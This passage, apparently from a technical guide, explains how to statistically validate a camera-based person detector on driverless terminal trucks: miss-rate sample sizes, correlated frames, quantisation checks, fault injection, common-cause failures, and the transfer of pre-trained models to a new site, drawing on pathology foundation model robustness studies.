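Werling and colleagues call this the "approval trap" and avoid it by using evidence about the system's design. In their example, three sensors vote on whether to brake. If the sensors fail independently, 1,000 test encounters give the same estimated failure rate as about 100,000 successful stops would in a black-box test of the complete system.

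At the terminal, showing that the scanner meets its limit of 1 miss in 10,000 encounters would take 29,956 encounters without a miss, or 75 days. Testing the two devices separately is practical, but the engineers can combine the results only if they also have evidence about how often the devices fail together.

### Many frames, few encounters

Misses tend to continue from one frame to the next, so each further frame of an encounter adds little information. If a test covers 3,000 encounters with 30 frames each, reporting it as 90,000 images makes it sound much stronger, although the footage is the same.

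Statisticians describe this with a correlation *ρ* between the results for two frames from the same encounter. It is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. With *N* frames in groups of *m*, the number of independent frames that would give an equally precise average is:

effective number = *N* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

With 90,000 frames in groups of 30 and a correlation of 0.9, the effective sample size is 90,000 / 27.1, or about 3,300 frames. If the engineers found no misses and treated all 90,000 frames as independent, they would claim a miss rate of at most 1 in 30,000, but the footage only supports a claim of at most about 1 in 1,100. That limit applies to single frames, whereas the requirement is to report each person in time.

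Counting encounters solves most of the problem, but encounters can still resemble one another. The same worker in the same dark jacket might cross a lane ten times during a shift. If the correlation among those ten encounters is 0.1, 3,000 encounters provide about as much evidence as 1,580 independent ones, and the engineers would need about 5,700 instead of the formula's 2,995. This adjustment is approximate for such rare events. Recording a few encounters from each of many shifts gives better evidence than recording every encounter for one week.

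### Covering the operating conditions

A test with no misses can also fail to reveal a weakness that appears only in unusual conditions. If 1 percent of encounters involve a crouching worker, a test of 2,995 encounters will include about 30. If the model detects all 30, the engineers can conclude only that it misses at most about 1 crouching worker in 10. The requirement covers people who are standing, crouching or half hidden, so the engineers need a minimum number of encounters for each.

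The usual way to plan such a test is to divide the operational design domain into cells. EASA suggests splitting each operating parameter into ranges and counting the data points in each combination of ranges. It also suggests checking, with standard statistical tests, whether simple properties such as brightness have the same distribution in the test data as in service. But these properties may not describe images well enough, since nobody can list every possible background.

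Testing every combination of operating parameters thoroughly is rarely possible, so EASA asks for an evaluation that covers all pairs. Hawkins lists six features for the stop-sign detector: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. With three or four levels each, these features form 1,728 combinations but only 183 pairs, such as heavy rain with dark surroundings. Each image covers 15 pairs, so about 20 well-chosen combinations can cover all 183.

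The terminal's 144 combinations of posture, lighting, weather and occlusion contain 73 pairs. Covering a pair once shows only that the test included it. To demonstrate a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 for each of the 16 pairs of posture and occlusion, the engineers would need at least 47,920 encounters, or 120 days' worth, even if these were spread evenly across the pairs. They will probably have to set looser limits for rare pairs and justify those limits by how seldom the pairs occur.

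Werling and colleagues show why changing one condition at a time is not enough. In their simulated example, a team tests whether four factors affect the distance at which a sensor detects a vehicle stopped partly in the lane: the vehicle's sideways offset, its angle, the speed of the approaching car and rain. The team first changes one factor at a time, running each of five combinations 20 times. It finds that offset and speed affect the detection distance but finds no significant effect from the angle.

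The team then tests all 16 combinations of high and low values six times each, for 96 runs instead of 100, and finds that the angle does matter, especially at high speed. The first experiment did not show this because it changed the angle only at low speed, where the angle has no effect in the formula that generated the data. The second design's estimates are also about a third more precise. A yard test could miss an effect in the same way if it tried crouching workers only in daylight and dim lamps only with standing workers.

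Difficult conditions will be more common in such a test than in service, so the raw miss rate no longer describes the yard. The engineers can correct for this by weighting each condition by its share of real encounters:

miss rate in service = Σᵢ (share of encounters in condition *i*) × (miss rate in condition *i*)

If the model misses 2 percent of people in a condition that accounts for 1 percent of encounters, that condition contributes 1 miss per 5,000 encounters, or a fifth of the camera's allowance.

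Robustness tests are meant to find the point at which performance becomes unacceptable. EASA distinguishes stability under ordinary disturbances, such as sensor noise, from robustness in adverse conditions, such as snow and fog. It also asks for tests with inputs from outside the operational design domain, and with cases that no requirement mentions but that might make the model fail. For the yard, these could include a cracked lens cover, a camera knocked a few degrees out of alignment, and a life-size picture of a person on the side of a container.

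In the stop-sign example, Hawkins adds images showing the extremes of each condition and combinations that human drivers find hard, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. Software creates these images where real ones are unavailable. The testers then increase artificial haze step by step. The chosen detector keeps its mean average precision at or above the required 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. If the expected fog were worse than that, the engineers could improve the data or the model, or restrict the vehicle to lighter fog.

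A haze level of 0.5 does not correspond to any stated visibility in metres, so a driver or traffic controller could not use it to decide when to stop the vehicle. At the terminal, the engineers would need to photograph test dummies in real fog, measure the visibility, and find which level of artificial haze affects the detector in the same way.

### Checking the version that runs on the truck

The model that passes these tests on a development computer may differ from the one on the truck. Engineers convert it to another file format, compile it for a particular processor and often reduce the precision of its numbers. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA memorandum by Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), calls for performance evidence during training, when training ends, and after developers have turned the model into an executable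 program.

Quantisation, which stores numbers at lower precision, shows how a small change can matter. An 8-bit format might represent a weight *w* as a whole number *q* between −127 and 127:

*q* = round(*w*/*s*), and the restored weight is *s* × *q*

The step size *s* is the largest weight divided by 127. If the largest weight is 1, the steps are about 0.008 apart and the rounding error is at most 0.004. If a single weight in the same group is 10, the steps are ten times wider, and every weight smaller than about 0.039 rounds to zero. Average accuracy may barely change, but if the detection threshold is 0.50, the detector will miss a crouching worker whose confidence score falls from 0.51 to 0.49.

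EASA covers this work in objectives IMP-04 to IMP-08.

| Objective | What it asks for | What it could mean at the terminal |
|---|---|---|
| IMP-04 | Identify and validate every change to the trained model | List the conversion, compilation and quantisation steps, with the version of each tool |
| IMP-05 | Develop the software and hardware with suitable rigour | Apply normal software controls and check timing and memory on the truck's processor |
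| IMP-06 | Verify that the changes have not harmed required properties | Compare the two versions' outputs on the same images |
| IMP-07 | Assess differences between the training and target platforms | Look for different mathematical libraries or image-resizing methods |
| IMP-08 | Measure the converted model's performance on the test set | Repeat the miss-rate test with the truck's version |

EASA distinguishes optimisations that affect the model's behaviour, such as quantisation or pruning (removing weights), from a change of file format. Engineers have to assess these optimisations as part of the learning process, so the version they test there should already include them. EASA also notes that existing hardware guidance does not fully cover graphics processors, partly because their internal timing can be hard to predict. The terminal's engineers should therefore record the longest frame-processing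 time as well as the average.

The engineers need to set the permitted differences before the comparison, and IMP-01 lists them among the implementation requirements. For the yard, they might require the reported distance to change by no more than 0.1 metres and the slowest frame to take no more than 100 milliseconds. They might also require the converted model to report a person in time in every encounter where the original does.

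The last requirement is stricter than comparing the total number of misses. If the model misses two people in 3,000 encounters both before and after conversion, its miss rate is unchanged, but the two versions may have missed four different people. That would suggest the conversion changed the model's behaviour near the detection threshold.

Even if the comparison finds no new misses, the engineers cannot simply reuse the original test result. Finding none in 2,995 encounters shows that the conversion adds at most 1 miss in 1,000, which equals the camera's whole allowance. If the original model has the same limit, the combined limit is 2 in 1,000. Running the full miss-rate test on the truck's processor is simpler. EASA does not require the separate platform analysis in IMP-07 if engineers verify all the model's properties on that processor. Comparing the versions still helps engineers find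 the step that caused a fault.

### Injecting perception errors

The stop-sign example ends with verification of the component, but ISO/PAS 8800 also requires engineers to integrate the parts in stages and check that the complete system meets its safety requirements. Zheng and colleagues explain that systems with foundation models need this because information can be lost or altered at every boundary as it passes from sensors to perception, planning and physical action. For example, a camera model might correctly detect a worker, but the tracking software might discard the detection because it arrived 50 milliseconds late.

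Fault injection tests these boundaries by giving the rest of the system wrong perception outputs. Engineers can do this in a closed-loop simulation, where the truck's actions change what happens next. They alter the true position of each simulated person and send the result to the planner. This does not require realistic images, so the test can cover many scenes quickly. It works equally well for purpose-built and inherited camera models, because the planner receives only their outputs.

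| Injected error | What the engineers check |
|---|---|
| The camera misses the person throughout the encounter | The scanner stops the truck by itself |
| The camera reports the person 0.3 seconds after the deadline | The truck stops, with 0.5 metres to spare instead of 2 |
| The camera reports the person, then loses them for a second | The truck keeps braking |
| The reported distance is 1 metre too long | The truck still stops 2 metres short |
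| The camera keeps sending the same old frame | The software detects the fault and stops the truck |

The simulated errors have to resemble those the camera model makes. Suppose the model processes a frame every 60 milliseconds, which gives eight frames before the half-second deadline, and the planner needs three detections in a row. If the simulation removes 5 percent of detections at random, the planner misses the deadline in about 1 encounter in 276. If the same 5 percent of missing frames come from encounters in which the model never detects the person, the planner misses it in 1 encounter in 20. Engineers can avoid underestimating the failure rate by replaying whole sequences of errors from the component tests.

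Late detections need similar care. Werling and colleagues advise against treating every late detection as a complete failure, because braking late can still prevent a collision or reduce its speed. If a truck at speed *v* starts to brake at a rate *a* with distance *d* remaining, it reaches the person at:

collision speed = √(*v*² − 2*ad*)

If *v*² is no greater than 2*ad*, the truck stops in time. Suppose the terminal's camera reports a person one second after the deadline. When the brakes respond, a truck travelling at 5 metres per second has only 2 metres left, and it hits the person at 3.9 metres per second. If both devices had missed the person completely, the truck would have hit them at 5 metres per second. The engineers still count the late report as a miss against the camera's allowance, but they can use the collision speed to estimate the injuries.

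Rare events are hard to measure even in simulation. Estimating a probability of 1 in 10 million to within 20 percent would take almost a billion ordinary runs. Engineers can instead make both sensors miss in every run, measure how often a collision follows, and multiply that rate by a separate estimate of how often both sensors miss. Werling and colleagues recommend related statistical methods when the real vehicle software runs inside the simulation, because each run then takes much longer.

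Track tests show whether the simulated truck behaves like the real one. The engineers run the same scenes on the track and in simulation, and compare when the brakes respond and where the truck stops. They can use a moving dummy to stage encounters that would be too dangerous with a person. For the example of the vehicle stopped between lanes, Werling and colleagues propose re-enacting the scene 1,000 times on a track, drawing the conditions at random from patterns in fleet data.

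The engineers also record all the sensor data and the true positions so that they can run later software on the same events. This is particularly useful for comparing pre-trained models, since every candidate can process the same footage. But the footage depends on how the truck braked at the time. If a new model would have made the truck brake earlier, the later frames don't show what the camera would have seen, and the engineers have to repeat the scene on the track or in simulation.

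### When the camera and scanner fail together

The engineers can look for joint failures by recording both devices during the same encounters. The scanner's records can help them find people the camera missed, but they need a third way to detect people both devices missed. For part of the test, staff could watch footage from fixed overhead cameras, or workers could carry radio tags.

Suppose that in 30,000 encounters the camera misses 20 times and the scanner 3 times, and that both miss the same person once. If they failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would be 20 × 3 / 30,000, or 0.002, so the chance of seeing even one would be about 1 in 500. The engineers should therefore treat this single joint failure as strong evidence of a common cause, even though each device misses about as often as its allowance permits.

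Seeing no joint failures is weaker evidence. If the scanner works during 59 camera misses in a row, the engineers can claim with 95 percent confidence that it fails in at most 5 percent of camera misses. Collecting 59 misses takes about five months at the camera's permitted rate. But a 5 percent failure rate would still mean 500 times the permitted number of joint failures. The limit for common causes is stricter, at 1 in 20,000 camera misses, and demonstrating it by observation would take about 410 years.

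The engineers therefore have to identify likely common causes and test them deliberately. For example, dense dust might be present in 1 percent of encounters. In dust, the camera might miss 5 percent of people and the scanner 0.5 percent, with these encounters accounting for half of each device's misses. Both devices would still meet their overall targets. Even if they failed independently within the dust, they would miss the same person there in 1 percent × 5 percent × 0.5 percent of all encounters, or 1 in 400,000, which is 25 times the joint target.

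| Condition | Share of encounters | Camera miss rate | Scanner miss rate | Joint misses per 10 million encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense dust | 1% | 5% | 0.5% | 25 |
| All other conditions | 99% | 0.05% | 0.005% | 0.25 |

An overall test would hide the problem, but a few hundred staged passes in dust could reveal it. Werling and colleagues recommend dividing the data by common cause and estimating the failure rates separately. The operator could solve the problem by stopping the trucks in dense dust, but would need a reliable way to detect it. If dust were the only common cause, stopping the trucks would reduce joint misses to about 1 in 39 million encounters without any change to the camera model.

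### Two models with the same pre-training

The same measurements apply if the second safeguard is another vision model, such as a runtime monitor. In that case, dust may matter less than what both models learned, or failed to learn, from the same images.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) mathematically analyses two sources of joint failure among classifiers trained on one dataset. Some errors depend on random choices during training, such as the starting weights. Retraining with different choices can make it much less likely that every model fails on the same input. Other errors occur because the dataset happens to lack the necessary examples, and retraining on the same data does little to fix them.

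If a kind of person appears in a share *p* of encounters, the chance that *n* independent training encounters include none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose workers in reflective capes appear in 1 encounter in 5,000. A dataset of 5,000 encounters has a 37 percent chance of containing none, in which case every model trained on it lacks the example. With 15,000 encounters, the chance falls to 5 percent. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the amount of data needed to reduce the rate of joint failures on a particular input to *γ* grows at least in proportion to log(1/*γ*).

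Separately trained heads on a shared backbone probably have a similar limitation. But the theorem is about worst cases, so the terminal cannot use it to estimate how often two particular models would fail together.

Models can make similar mistakes even without a common pre-trained backbone. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) compared the errors of different models on the same data. On a housing dataset, the errors of all the models were positively correlated, and those of two neural networks strongly so. This result does not show how much a shared backbone would increase the correlation when the task is finding people.

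*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) proposes two measures that compare detectors' errors object by object. Coverage is the share of objects that at least one detector gets right, and certainty is the share that all of them get right. Both are averaged over the test images and count false detections as errors. Suppose two detectors process an image of a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both find the person, one finds the bicycle and neither finds the dog. Coverage is then two-thirds and certainty is one-third. Older measures that require a completely correct image would give zero for both.

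Coverage is an upper limit on what any voting rule can achieve, since no vote can recover an object that every detector gets wrong. If the truck brakes when either detector reports a person, it can come close to that limit but will also react to both detectors' false alarms. If it waits for both to agree, it will have fewer false alarms but miss everyone either detector misses. Nagao and Machida tested their measures on images from a driving simulator. For the yard, the engineers should count only missed people, per encounter, because an average that mixes misses with false alarms could make a dangerous pair of detectors look acceptable.

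They could then measure the effect of the shared backbone. Detectors A and B would each have a separately trained head on the same frozen DINOv3 model, while detector C would be the small detector trained from random weights. All three would process the same 30,000 encounters. Suppose each detector misses 30 people, with 12 missed by both A and B and 3 missed by both A and C. If the failures were independent, either pair would average 0.03 joint misses.

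In this invented result, replacing B with C removes three-quarters of the joint misses, so C is the better partner for A. A and C still have 100 times as many joint misses as they would if their misses were independent. One likely reason is that the heads of A and B and the whole of C were trained on the same 8,000 yard images. The engineers could add footage of the people whom both A and C missed, retrain both and repeat the comparison on new encounters. Until the overlap is much smaller, the safety case should use the measured joint miss rate of 1 in 10,000, with an allowance for uncertainty, instead of the 1 in 1 million obtained by multiplying the two miss rates.

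## Moving the system to a new site

All the camera model's test results so far come from the first terminal. The second has dimmer lamps, different clothing and its own rules, so the engineers have to work out which results still hold there. Pre-training on more than a billion varied images probably makes the backbone less likely to fail in an unfamiliar yard, but measurements from hospitals show that it does not remove the problem.

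### What changes between sites

| What changes | Example at the second terminal | Possible effect on the camera model |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras and mounting | A new lens, or a mount that tilts by one degree | People look larger, smaller or further away |
| Light | Dimmer lamps with wider gaps between them | Dark clothing blends into the background |
| Clothing | Grey rain capes instead of orange vests | People resemble wet asphalt |
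| Equipment | Forklifts and open-sided buggies | New objects hide people or look like them |
| Local practice | Staff crouch to check container seals | A rare kind of encounter becomes common |

Even a one-degree change in the camera's angle can matter. Suppose the truck's software estimates distance from where a person's feet appear in the image, using a camera 2.5 metres above the ground. The feet of a person 12 metres away are 11.8 degrees below the horizontal. If a mechanic fits the camera pointing one degree lower than the software assumes, the software will calculate 13.1 metres. The braking contract allows an error of only 1 metre, so the truck could brake too late for a person it had detected correctly. Some differences don't show up in the images at all. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a software module that works in Celsius inside a system that expects Fahrenheit.

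Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) explain in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* why pre-training leaves models vulnerable to a change of site. Self-supervised learning rewards features that capture any recurring structure in the images. The colour of a site's lamps recurs as reliably as the shape of a person, so a backbone may learn both, and a head trained on its features can use lamp colour as a shortcut for detecting people. For example, the operator might add thousands of pictures of empty lanes at the second terminal to a training set whose workers are nearly all at the first. The head could then lower its training loss by treating dim light as a sign that nobody is there.

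### How strongly features encode the hospital

The best measurements of this effect come from pathology. The driving study with redrawn camera images is weaker evidence about a change of site, because it kept every street and vehicle in place. In pathology, each laboratory slices, stains and scans tissue in its own way, which slightly changes how the slides look. A pathology foundation model turns small patches of a slide into features, and hospitals or companies train heads on those features to recognise disease.

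De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten public models on 2,000 patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres. For each patch, they found the 50 others with the most similar features. Their Robustness Index compares how many of these neighbours share the patch's cancer type with how many come from the same centre:

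*R*ₖ = Σᵢ Σⱼ **1**(*y*ⱼ = *y*ᵢ) / Σᵢ Σⱼ **1**(*c*ⱼ = *c*ᵢ)

Here *i* runs over all patches and *j* over the *k* = 50 neighbours of each, *y* is the cancer type, *c* is the centre, and **1**(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If an average patch has 30 neighbours with the same cancer type and 40 from the same centre, the index is 0.75. An index below 1 means the centre influences the features more than the disease does.

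The scores ranged from 0.74 for Phikon-v2 to 1.2 for Virchow2, the only model above 1. A simple classifier trained on the features identified the correct centre for 93 to 99 percent of patches, but the correct cancer type for only 69 to 83 percent.

De Jong and colleagues also classified each patch by the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours, so they could see which neighbours had caused a wrong answer. For the two cancers with samples from all five centres, more than 95 percent of the closest misleading neighbours with Phikon-v2 came from the patch's own centre, compared with about a fifth expected by chance.

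*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the problem with a larger benchmark, PathoROB. It tested 20 models on tissue from 34 medical centres and found deficits in all of them. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute behind much of the work, reported in June 2026 that the source hospital could be predicted from the models' features with 88 to 98 percent accuracy. In one case, a model confidently labelled a malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital the model associated with healthy tissue. Larger models with more diverse training data did best, so broad pre-training helps but does not eliminate the problem.

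PathoROB changed the definition of the index. It ignores neighbours that share both the disease and the hospital, since they don't show which of the two made the patches similar. Among neighbours that share only one of the two, the index is the fraction that share the disease. This index runs from 0 to 1, so a score of 0.8 on PathoROB is not comparable with 0.8 in the earlier study.

### When encoding the site does harm

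A model can encode the site strongly and still work well. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) tested seven models on grading prostate cancer. Classifiers were 72 to 80 percent accurate when trained and tested on patches from the same slide, but only 47 to 60 percent accurate on a slide they had not seen. HistoEncoder, whose features revealed the slide most clearly, was also the most accurate on new slides. The study used only nine slides, all from one hospital, so it measured differences between slides rather than between sites.

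*Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo, 2025) found a moderate link between how clearly a model's features separated hospitals and how poorly it classified tumours. The study tested eight models on 621 slides from two Spanish hospitals with different scanners. It scored separation from 0 (complete overlap) to 1 (clear separation). KEEP scored 0.03, while PLIP, the least accurate model, scored 0.69. Across the models, these scores accounted for 43 percent of the variation in accuracy with a simple similarity-based classifier and 35 percent with a trained head. Training a head therefore removed some of the harm, but the study did not test the models at a third hospital.

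Grisi and colleagues measured the effect for each tissue sample, using a score they call the Cross-confounder Robustness Margin, or CRoMa. They take the average distance *d*₁ from a sample's features to its five nearest neighbours with the same diagnosis from other hospitals, and the average distance *d*₂ to its five nearest neighbours with a different diagnosis from the same hospital. The margin is:

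CRoMa = (*d*₂ − *d*₁) / (*d*₂ + *d*₁)

If *d*₁ is 0.2 and *d*₂ is 0.3, the margin is 0.2. A negative margin means the sample resembles other diseases from its own hospital more than it resembles the same disease elsewhere.

On a dataset of lymph-node tissue, 13 of 20 models had a positive median margin. But every model had samples with negative margins, and the share at or below zero ranged from 9 percent for GenBio-PathFM to 99 percent for Hibou-L. PathoROB's index could not show this, partly because it gives only one score per model. It also left out more than half of the samples in this dataset, because none of their nearest neighbours were of the two kinds it counts.

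Specialised pre-training did not guarantee robustness either. Grisi and colleagues included DINOv2, a model trained on ordinary photographs, and its median margin was higher than those of 11 of the 20 pathology models. But it was the least accurate at recognising tumours, so it would be a poor replacement for them.

The researchers then trained simple classifiers on data in which hospital and diagnosis increasingly coincided. Models with higher median margins tended to lose less accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.88 to 0.93 at hospitals represented in the training data and 0.64 to 0.85 at others, so the margin is a useful warning before training but cannot replace a test at the new site. It also works only for differences that someone has recorded. At the terminal, the engineers could compare labelled crops of workers and empty lanes from both yards, but they could not use the margin to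 detect the effect of a lens coating that nobody had noted.

### Repairing the images or the features

Laboratories have two common ways to reduce these differences without retraining the backbone. Stain normalisation adjusts the colours of each image to match a reference slide. Batch correction adjusts the features using statistics from each site, for example to give every hospital's features the same average.

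Kömen and colleagues found that such repairs, along with choosing a more robust model, considerably reduced the risk of diagnostic errors but did not eliminate it. Ebbert and Della Corte's summary of that work adds that accuracy still fell across medical centres even when stain normalisation and batch correction were combined. *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also says that stain normalisation has had limited success. *Sources of Batch Effects in Histopathology* notes that several well-known batch-correction methods came from gene-expression research and do not transfer directly to images.

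Laboratories differ in more than colour, so matching colour leaves other differences, such as the thickness of the tissue slice. De Jong and colleagues point out that batch correction can also damage information about disease, because hospitals treat different patients and the features that reveal the hospital may also reflect disease. A similar repair at the terminal would be to brighten the images from the second yard. This might help with dim lamps, but it could not restore the outline of a worker whom the camera had recorded as uniformly black.

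### A careful validation and the groups it missed

EAGLE is one of the most thoroughly validated adapted pathology models. It predicts from a slide whether a lung tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene, which affects which drug the patient should receive first. To build it, Campanella, Kumar and colleagues (*Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, 2025) fine-tuned an open model on 5,174 slides from the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. They measured performance as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen tumour with the mutation a higher score than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

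On other slides from the same centre, the AUC was 0.847. Across all external slides it was 0.870, but it varied by site. At Mount Sinai, also in New York, it ranged from 0.870 to 0.884 across three scanners. It was 0.808 in Munich and 0.772 at Sahlgrenska University Hospital in Sweden. The 1,484 external scans include up to three scans of the same Mount Sinai slide, so they represent fewer than 1,484 independent cases.

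The researchers then ran a four-month silent trial, in which EAGLE processed new cases as they arrived but did not affect treatment. They had limited its intended use to primary tumours, because the AUC was 0.90 on these but only 0.75 on tumours that had spread, and had fixed the decision thresholds using earlier cases. On 197 new primary samples, the AUC was 0.890, and the model could have replaced 18 to 43 percent of rapid genetic tests, depending on the thresholds. The trial took place at the hospital that had supplied the training slides, so it tested the model on new patients and in live operation, but not at a new site.

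An independent group later supplied that evidence. Rakaee, Nassar and colleagues (2026), in *Ancestry-Associated Performance Variability of Open-Source AI Models for EGFR Prediction*, tested EAGLE on 1,759 patients at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston and 339 in a European study. The AUC was good overall, at 0.83 in Boston and 0.81 in the European study. But in Boston it was only 0.68 for Asian patients and 0.66 for samples from the lining of the lungs. The estimate for Asian patients is uncertain (95 percent confidence interval 0.55 to 0.78), but the higher frequency of the mutation in this group did not explain the gap.

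Rakaee and colleagues kept EAGLE's two-threshold method but used thresholds of 0.03 and 0.95, whereas the closest pair in the silent trial was 0.038 and 0.995, so their results don't show how well the original thresholds would have worked at the new hospitals. Similarly, a detector threshold chosen at the first terminal may not work at the second. Even if the detector still scores people higher than shadows there, both scores may be lower, and the threshold could then reject the people.

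DeepGEM, a competing model trained on Chinese patients, had an AUC of 0.52 for Asian patients in Boston, about the same as guessing. An operator should therefore not assume that a model will work at a new site just because the people there seem similar to those in the training data.

### Accepting a new site

The terminal's engineers can begin by surveying the site, using the operational design domain as a checklist. They visit by day, at night and in rain, measure the light beneath the lamps and halfway between them, and photograph the clothing and equipment in use. They also ask supervisors where people take shortcuts. The camera's requirement assumes that everyone who enters a truck's path is visible from 12 metres away, so the engineers must check every blind corner again. If a corner hides people until the truck is closer than that, a better perception model will not help, and the operator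 needs a fence or a lower speed limit.

The engineers then compare images from the two terminals. A common method is to train a classifier to predict which site an image came from. If it does no better than chance on new images, the engineers have found no difference. But the pathology results suggest that they will almost always find one. Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology*, trained a simple classifier to identify which of five scanners had produced a slide. Its accuracy on a separate dataset was 98.6 to 100 percent, depending on the foundation model.

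A difference between sites therefore does not justify refusing the second terminal, and with thousands of images, statistical significance shows little about safety. The comparison is more useful for deciding which images to label. The engineers can compare night images from the two sites, find those from the second terminal that are furthest from any labelled image, and inspect them to find out why they differ.

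The next step is shadow mode, in which the model runs on live data at the site but its output controls nothing. At the second terminal, human drivers would operate trucks fitted with the cameras and computer. They should not see the model's output, or they might start to rely on it. Shadow mode exposes the model to local clothing and weather without putting anyone at risk from it. But it cannot test the brakes, and a human driver may pass people at different distances than a driverless truck would.

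People then label the recorded encounters, and the engineers run the miss-rate test under the same rules as at the first terminal. The engineers decide which local conditions to report separately before they see any results.

A good result in shadow mode justifies a limited opening.

| Stage at the second terminal | Operation | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One truck at half speed on dry days, with an attendant who can stop it | Braking distances match those at the first terminal |
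| 2 | Three trucks at half speed, including dry nights | No unexplained misses in the labelled footage |
| 3 | Full speed by day and on dry nights, half speed in daytime rain | Camera and scanner misses do not coincide more than the safety case allows |
| 4 | All conditions, including night rain | Staged trials meet the limit for night rain |

The operator should write down its criteria for refusal before it pays for new trucks and lamps. It should refuse the site, or the affected part of it, if:

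- a common condition is outside the operational design domain and the site cannot prevent it
- the miss rate in any important condition exceeds its limit, and the trucks cannot reliably detect and avoid that condition
- the camera and scanner miss the same person and nobody can find and remove the cause
- the site's managers will not maintain the lighting, fences or clothing rules on which the safety case depends.

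### Estimating accuracy without labels

Labelling six weeks of footage is slow, so the engineers may want to estimate the miss rate from unlabelled images. Several methods can do this, but each depends on an assumption that may not hold at a new site.

One method gives more weight to old test results that resemble the new site. For an image *x*, the weight is:

*w*(*x*) = *p*new(*x*) / *p*old(*x*)

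The engineers multiply each result by its weight and take the average. They can estimate the weights with the classifier that distinguishes the two sites. This works if the correct label for an image is the same at both sites and every kind of image at the new site also occurs at the old one. But if the classifier separates the sites almost perfectly, nearly all the old images get a weight close to zero, and the estimate depends on a handful of images. If grey rain capes never appeared at the first terminal, weighting the old results can't measure how the model handles them.

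Another method uses the model's confidence to estimate its error rate at the new site. Suppose the scanner registers an object and the camera model decides whether it is a person. At the first terminal, the model is wrong in 1 case in 1,000, so the engineers choose a confidence level that 1 answer in 1,000 falls below. If 4 answers in 1,000 fall below that level at the second terminal, they estimate an error rate of 4 in 1,000. This can work when unfamiliar images make the model less confident. But if the model is 98 percent sure that a worker in a grey cape is wet asphalt, the method counts that answer as correct, just as it would count the malignant patch that a model confidently called normal.

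The method would be even weaker without the scanner. A detector scores only the boxes it reports, so a person it misses may have no box and no score. The average confidence could therefore be high even when the detector misses people.

A further method counts disagreements between two models. If models A and B miss shares *e*A and *e*B of all encounters, and both miss the same person in a share *j*, then the share *D* in which exactly one of them misses is:

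*D* = *e*A + *e*B − 2*j*

The engineers can observe *D* without labels if they rule out false alarms, but they cannot observe *j*. In the earlier comparison, two detectors with the same DINOv3 backbone each missed 30 people in 30,000 encounters, including 12 whom both missed, so they would disagree about 36 people. An engineer who assumed no joint misses would estimate 18 misses per detector instead of 30. The more the models' training has in common, the more this method is likely to underestimate the number of misses.

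No method based only on images can detect every kind of shift. For example, the two terminals have different rules about drivers in parked, open-sided vehicles. Identical images of such a driver would produce identical label-free estimates at both terminals, even though the model's answer would be right at only one of them. The engineers can use these estimates to decide which footage to label first, and a poor estimate is a good reason to delay opening. They still need the labelled test even if the estimate is good.

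### Night rain at the second terminal

Suppose the second terminal also has 400 encounters a day. The standard test of 2,995 encounters without a miss would take 7.5 days. But only 2 percent of encounters, or about eight a day, happen in rain at night. Collecting 2,995 of those would take 374 days.

Suppose too that the frozen DINOv3 detector misses 2 percent of people in night rain and 0.05 percent in all other conditions. Its average miss rate is:

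0.98 × 0.05% + 0.02 × 2% = 0.089%

This is below the limit of 0.1 percent, but the rate in night rain is 20 times that limit.

| Condition | Encounters a year | Miss rate | Misses a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night rain | 2,920 | 2% | 58 |
| All other conditions | 143,080 | 0.05% | 72 |
| Total | 146,000 | 0.089% | 130 |

Nearly half of the misses happen in night rain, which makes up only 2 percent of encounters. Rain can also impair the laser scanner and lengthen the stopping distance, so these misses are probably more dangerous than the others. A small increase in night rain, from 2 to 2.6 percent of encounters, would push the same model's average miss rate over the overall limit.

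A short test could easily miss the problem. About 60 of 2,995 encounters would be in night rain, and the model would have a 30 percent chance of detecting everyone in them. The engineers therefore plan to spend six weeks in shadow mode and report results for night rain separately. They expect about 16,800 encounters, which would take one person about 140 hours to label at 30 seconds each.

In this invented test, the DINOv3 detector missed 15 people, seven of them in the 336 encounters in night rain. The small detector trained from random weights missed 49, including 22 in night rain. The engineers had agreed to keep DINOv3 only if it missed clearly fewer people at the second terminal, so they keep it. Outside night rain, it missed eight people in 16,464 encounters. If the encounters are independent, the miss rate there is at most 0.88 per 1,000, with 95 percent confidence. The terminal can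 begin its staged opening in all conditions except night rain.

Finding a serious weakness takes much less time than proving that a model meets a strict limit. The engineers can rule out a miss rate of 2 percent with 95 percent confidence after 149 night-rain encounters without a miss, or about 19 days' worth. Ruling out a rate of 0.1 percent takes about 20 times as many encounters, so they need staged trials.

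The engineers park a truck with its brakes locked, wet the lane with sprinklers and ask volunteers to walk past at different distances and in different clothes. At 40 passes an hour for six hours a night, 2,995 passes take 13 nights. Repeated passes by the same people are not independent, so the engineers might need about 5,700 passes, or 24 nights. They also have to show that the sprinklers resemble real rain. It is some evidence of this if the detector misses about 2 percent of people in both the staged passes and the 336 real encounters.

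The current detector would almost certainly miss someone on the first night, so the engineers would stop the trial and look for the cause. They could install brighter lamps or train the head on the staged footage, then restart the count. Until a new version passes, the trucks stop when it rains at night. This costs the operator little, as long as rain sensors and lighting schedules can reliably identify these conditions.

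### Retraining for each site or using one model

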